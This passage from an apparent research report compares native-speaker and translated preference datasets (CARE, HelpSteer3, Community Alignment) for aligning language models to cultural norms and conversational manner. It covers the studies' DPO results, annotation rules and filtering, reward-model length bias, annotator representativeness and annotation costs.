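In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) compared native and translated preference data directly. They collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and native speakers' judgements of about 31,700 responses. The questions fall into five categories: cultural entities (such as where a certain rice wine comes from), opinions, social norms, everyday common sense, and literacy (proverbs, slang and literature). Because existing collections had little on norms and everyday life, native speakers who had lived abroad searched forums for posts about culture shock and then wrote about 650 more questions. One was whether it is appropriate in China to address older people by their first names.

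Nine models answered each question, and native annotators ranked the answers and scored them from 1 to 10. For each culture, additional annotators scored samples of 75 questions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese.

The task made high agreement likely. Annotators had a reference answer and instructions to consider accuracy, relevance and detail. They had to score any answer with wrong information below 6 and give correct answers higher scores for more useful detail. The researchers also left out highly controversial questions. Two annotators who followed these rules could agree almost perfectly even if they preferred opposite tones. The rule about detail would also hide a preference for shorter answers.

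Guo and colleagues then used DPO to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking the highest-scored answer to each question as the chosen response and the lowest-scored as the rejected one. For comparison, they trained the same models on translations of two English collections, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and on HelpSteer3, whose multilingual labels come from people fluent in each language. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 150 new questions per culture against human reference answers. The table gives the average scores in Chinese.

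| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, native | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE, native | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

Only CARE raised Gemma's score. HelpSteer3 lowered it more than either translated collection did, so native labels on general prompts were not enough to improve Gemma's answers about Chinese culture. HelpSteer3 also did worst for Qwen, but it roughly tied with OpenOrca for Llama and did best of all for Mistral.

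CARE gave the highest score of the DPO datasets in 10 of 12 cases across the three languages. But in Arabic, the translated UltraFeedback data improved all four models and did as well as CARE for Llama (3.88 against 3.87).

In Japanese, the natively annotated HelpSteer3 data beat translated OpenOrca for three of the four models, but this may be because it changed the models less. HelpSteer3 barely changed the models' scores, while OpenOrca lowered all four. OpenOrca supplied 12,900 Japanese pairs and HelpSteer3 only about 200, which would have allowed about five training steps if the researchers used the same settings as for CARE.

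### How much the native labels contributed

CARE's training and test questions come from the same collection, whereas the other datasets contain general requests, so this shared topic could explain much of CARE's advantage. CARE's labels also came from people, whereas GPT-4 ranked the responses in UltraFeedback, and OpenOrca's developers assumed that GPT-4's response was always better than Llama's. The experiment therefore compared native human labels with translated machine labels, not with translated human labels.

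A smaller experiment with Llama varied the topic of the training pairs. Training on Chinese pairs about only foreign cultures raised the model's score on questions about China from 3.78 to 4.69, and adding pairs about China raised it to 4.87. In Arabic, pairs about foreign cultures lowered the score on questions about Arab culture from 3.30 to 2.98, and adding pairs about Arab culture raised it to 3.50. Topic evidently mattered a lot in Arabic but explains only a small part of the gain in Chinese. Some of the Chinese gain may come from learning to give fuller answers, which CARE's annotators had to reward and GPT-4o's scoring instructions also favoured.

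Guo and colleagues also tested MAPO, a method that ranks a model's own answers with a translation model instead of human judgements. On CARE's questions, MAPO raised the average score across the 12 cases by 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for DPO on the native labels. The native labels were also more reliable, improving all 12 scores while MAPO improved nine. This suggests that a developer could still get much of the benefit by using the questions without native judgements of the responses.

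GPT-4o's scores support the same conclusion. When GPT-4o could see a human reference answer, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native annotators' scores. A model with the same reference answers could probably have labelled most of the training pairs as the annotators did. So for factual questions, native speakers may contribute more by writing questions and answers than by comparing responses.

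Training on more Japanese text made a larger difference than training on preference labels. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with additional pretraining and example answers in Japanese. Scores on the Japanese questions rose from 2.63 for the original Llama to 5.69 for its Swallow version, and from 5.09 to 6.51 for Gemma. Training these Swallow versions on CARE added 0.32 and 0.10 points respectively. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from Japanese text than from Japanese preferences, at least for cultural knowledge.

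None of these scores measures manner. GPT-4o's instructions asked about accuracy, depth and relevance, even for questions about social norms.

A side result in CARE nevertheless suggests that native speakers would judge manner well. Guo and colleagues asked them which questions they could answer confidently without looking anything up. Japanese speakers could do this for 87 per cent of the questions about social norms but only 17 per cent of those about cultural entities. The figures were 96 and 50 per cent for Chinese speakers, and 100 and 70 per cent for Arabic speakers. An annotator from Osaka may have to look up where a dish comes from, but probably not whether a reply to a customer sounds rude.

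### Prompting instead of training

CARE also partially tests LILT's claim that no prompt can fully override a tone learned from English feedback. Before each question, Guo and colleagues put a short instruction telling the model to role-play a native Chinese, Arab or Japanese person familiar with the culture and its traditions. The table averages the scores over the three languages.

| Model | Untrained | Role-play prompt | CARE training | Both |
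|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.64 | 5.23 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.23 | 5.65 | 5.55 | 5.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.24 | 3.38 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.75 |

On average, the role-play prompt did slightly better than CARE training for Qwen, equally well for Mistral, and much worse for Gemma and Llama. Gemma's average fell mainly because the prompt lowered its Arabic score by more than a point. The role-play prompt beat training in three of the 12 separate cases. The researchers also tried a prompt asking the models to reason step by step, and at least one of the two prompts beat training in five cases.

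Training was therefore the more dependable method, as LILT would expect, but prompting sometimes matched it. This result is weak evidence about tone, because the prompt had to draw out cultural facts, and a model can't state a fact it has never learned. Politeness is different if the model already knows the polite forms but uses others by default. The prompt also assigned the model a persona without specifying how to write. An instruction to use *Sie*, or to mention the letter's strengths before its faults, would be a fairer test of LILT's claim. As earlier sections reported, Gemma 3 nearly always followed explicit instructions about formality when translating, but examples of Persian politeness in a prompt helped Llama 3 less than DPO did.

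### Native judgements under English instructions

HelpSteer3 covers ordinary requests, so its labels could be better evidence of conversational manner than CARE's. The prompts in its multilingual part come from conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023 and chose to share. That part has 8,063 samples, of which about 560 (7.0 per cent) are in Japanese and about 500 (6.2 per cent) are in German. The language-services company Translated recruited the annotators for the multilingual part, and Scale AI recruited those for the English parts.

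Wang and colleagues asked annotators to score each response for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, using guidelines adapted from their English-only project. None of the scores is for politeness or formality. An annotator who found a Korean answer disrespectful could lower its helpfulness score, but the criteria wouldn't prompt them to look for disrespect. The guidelines penalise unwarranted changes of style during a conversation, which could teach a reward model to stick with *du* or *Sie* throughout a conversation, but not which one to start with.

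Under one rule, if a user writes in Chinese and the model answers in Japanese, the response loses four points for coherence, but an English answer loses only two, because "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". That may be true of many people who used ChatGPT in early 2023, but it is a poor assumption to make about everyone who might use a Chinese assistant.

Annotators must justify each choice in English so that the project's managers can check work in 13 languages. This restricts the pool to people who write English comfortably, and they may be more used to English conversational norms than other speakers of their language are. The requirement also makes complaints about register especially hard to explain, because an annotator who dislikes a Japanese verb ending must describe in English a distinction that English lacks.

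The treatment of disagreement could hide differences in norms more directly. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five Japanese annotators compare the two responses to the draft letter, with positive numbers favouring the softened one, and give these scores:

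−2, −2, 1, 2, 2

The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2. Their average, 1.67, rounds to 2, which means the softened response is "better". A three-to-two split is therefore recorded as a clear preference, and the scores of the two people who wanted directness are dropped. If only three people had judged the pair and given −2, 1 and 2, the whole pair would have been dropped.

This filter makes sense for factual questions, where an outlying score is probably a mistake. For questions of manner, it removes evidence that speakers of the same language want different things. It also makes the agreement statistics hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues calculated the multilingual part's high agreement (weighted kappa of 0.857) after filtering.

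Wang and colleagues also excluded pairs with an average score near zero from reward model training, though they published them. Such pairs were more common in the multilingual data, where judgements clustered around "no difference", than in the English data, where most annotators had a definite preference. When two responses are equally accurate but readers disagree about the tone, the readers' scores will often average out to zero. A developer interested in conversational norms would want to keep those pairs, along with each annotator's individual score.

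### A weaker preference for length

Despite these instructions, HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that labels from other languages favor a different response structure. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.3 70B, one on the English parts of the dataset and one on the multilingual part. They tested both on RM-Bench, an English test in which one response contains a deliberate error and the responses vary in length and formatting. The table shows how often each model preferred a short correct response.

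| The incorrect response is | English labels (%) | Multilingual labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Also short | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Long | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Long, with headings, lists or bold type | 54.9 | 76.7 |

The two reward models detected errors equally well when both responses were short. When the incorrect response was longer, accuracy fell by 25 points for the English-trained model and 6 for the multilingual one. Formatting had a smaller effect, but it also affected the English-trained model more. One would expect this if English annotators rewarded length more than annotators working in other languages did.

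The companies that managed the annotators may also have trained them differently, and the prompts came from different sources, so either could help explain the result. The difference in prompts probably doesn't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, whose English prompts come from the same collection of shared conversations as the multilingual ones. On the hardest part of the test, where the incorrect response has the advantage in length or formatting, the HelpSteer2 model scored 64.5 per cent, compared with 71.1 for HelpSteer3's English model and 80.0 for the multilingual one. To separate the effect of language from that of management, a researcher could ask each company's annotators to label the same set of English pairs. If Translated's annotators also gave little weight to length in English, their training would be the more likely cause.

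A developer who relied on English benchmarks would probably choose the English labels anyway. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train Llama 3.3. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, Llama's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. No German or Japanese users compared the two versions, so these scores don't show which one they would prefer.

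### Choosing from what is on offer

Native speakers can reveal a preference only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 models that six American and French companies had developed. Suppose that 5 per cent of these models' Japanese answers to requests for criticism begin by acknowledging the user's effort, and that Japanese readers strongly prefer this opening. If two responses are independent draws, the share of pairs in which exactly one has the opening is

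2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent

Even if all of HelpSteer3's roughly 560 Japanese pairs came from requests for criticism, only about 54 would contain any evidence of the preference. If 1 per cent of answers had the opening, the number would fall to 11. Most of those pairs would also differ in accuracy or detail, which might decide the label. If no model used the opening, the labels would contain no evidence of the preference, just as they contain none about *Sie* when both responses use it.

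In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) showed this limit for values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel recommendations, participants chose among a default answer from Llama and three that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as secular or traditional values, and self-expression or security. Participants' choices varied widely within every country.

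The 21 language models the researchers tested differed much less. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Annotators who wanted such an answer would usually have had none to choose.

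Zhang and colleagues then asked what a model could learn from such limited choices. They used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the pairs, always favouring one chosen value to make the labels as consistent as they could. Training barely moved the policy towards that value when the candidates were four answers from one model or PRISM's original answers from 21 models. They also told a single model to write four answers representing diverse values in one go. Policies trained on these answers beat the original policies about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The labelling method was the same throughout, so the difference came from the candidate answers.

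For manner, this means replacing American annotators with Japanese ones could achieve very little if the responses stayed the same. The experiment did not test manner, and a machine judge supplied the labels, so the effect may be larger or smaller for directness or register.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Meta built on this finding, is among the largest sources of native speakers' preferences. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose between an ordinary Llama answer and three others that the model had written to express different values. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much speakers of a language disagree, which HelpSteer3's filtered labels do not show. Annotators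 also explained 44 per cent of their choices.

A developer could use the same technique to vary style, for example by asking a model for four Japanese responses to the draft letter that point out the same faults but differ in directness, politeness level and layout. This would make rare styles more common among the candidates, but it would not supply styles that the model doesn't know. Native speakers would have to write responses in those styles themselves.

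*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the Community Alignment dataset to test whether people prefer responses that agree with them, which is close to a question of manner. In the English part, the chosen response was more agreeable than its rival in 16.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7 per cent. The balance was similarly even in the dataset as a whole, so there is no sign that speakers of the other four languages want much more agreement than English speakers do. However, the English part makes up 28.7 per cent of the whole, which would dilute any difference between English and the other languages, and in two thirds of the English comparisons the responses were equally agreeable. Agreement is also not the same as gentleness, since a response can reject a user's opinion politely.

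### Which native speakers?

Native speakers who work as annotators are not necessarily typical of their language community. CARE's main annotators were two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese university students or graduates. The researchers sought people with experience abroad because it helps them notice what is peculiar to their own culture. That experience is useful for writing questions about culture shock, but it may be a disadvantage when judging tone, because someone who has studied for years in the United States may no longer mind an American style of criticism. Two people also can't represent the Arabic-speaking world, where customs and forms of address differ from Morocco to Iraq.

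HelpSteer3 used many more annotators but did not separate varieties of a language. Its Chinese samples mix simplified and traditional characters, and its multilingual annotators included people in mainland China (12.9 per cent), Taiwan (6.0 per cent) and Hong Kong (2.5 per cent). A reward model trained on the combined labels would learn an average of these groups' preferences, weighted by how many samples each group judged.

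Community Alignment comes closest to a representative sample. It has subsets from all five countries that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity and include 2,215 annotators in total. Even so, ten judgements of one prompt give only a rough estimate. If six of ten people prefer the softened response, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below half. Researchers can pool many prompts to estimate a general preference for softness, but they would still need enough people from each age group and region to see how it varies between them.

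It is sometimes more important for annotators to represent an assistant's users, such as a bank's customers, than the population as a whole. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish national project whose models include an assistant for public administration. An official writing to a citizen in Polish would normally use formal address, so annotators for such an assistant would have the context to judge register.

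### Cost and current practice

Large native datasets remain uncommon. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, released multilingual preference data in 2023, but most of it is in English and Spanish, and Wang and colleagues criticise its limited quality control and simple prompts. A consortium of six Polish research institutions built PLLuM's preference dataset of 100,000 items with government funding. They started the project partly because ChatGPT's Polish was uneven and its knowledge of Polish culture was shallow, neither of which concerns conversational norms.

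Commercial developers evidently still think human judgement is worth paying for. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists for data annotation in 2025, either directly or through other companies, even though the three developers had the strongest models available for the work. The hiring alone does not show whether those specialists judge tone in their own language, or what instructions they are given about it.

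Native annotation is expensive mainly because it takes time. Meta paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and CARE paid its Chinese and Arabic annotators $18 an hour. The Norwegian raters described in the previous section needed 15 to 20 hours for 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. At four minutes, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with three judgements each would take 2,000 hours. That would cost $36,000 at CARE's rate and between $56,000 and $180,000 at Meta's. These estimates are for one language and exclude recruitment and checking.

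A developer who only wants to know whether English labels are wrong about manner could spend much less. Native speakers could relabel a sample of translated pairs, and their labels could replace the artificially reversed ones in the two-copy experiment proposed in the previous section. Unlike the CARE comparison, that experiment would keep the topic and amount of data the same. Before paying for any training, the developer could have 20 native speakers judge each of 500 pairs that differ only in manner, to see how often they reverse the English preference. This would take about 670 hours and cost roughly $12,000 at CARE's rate.
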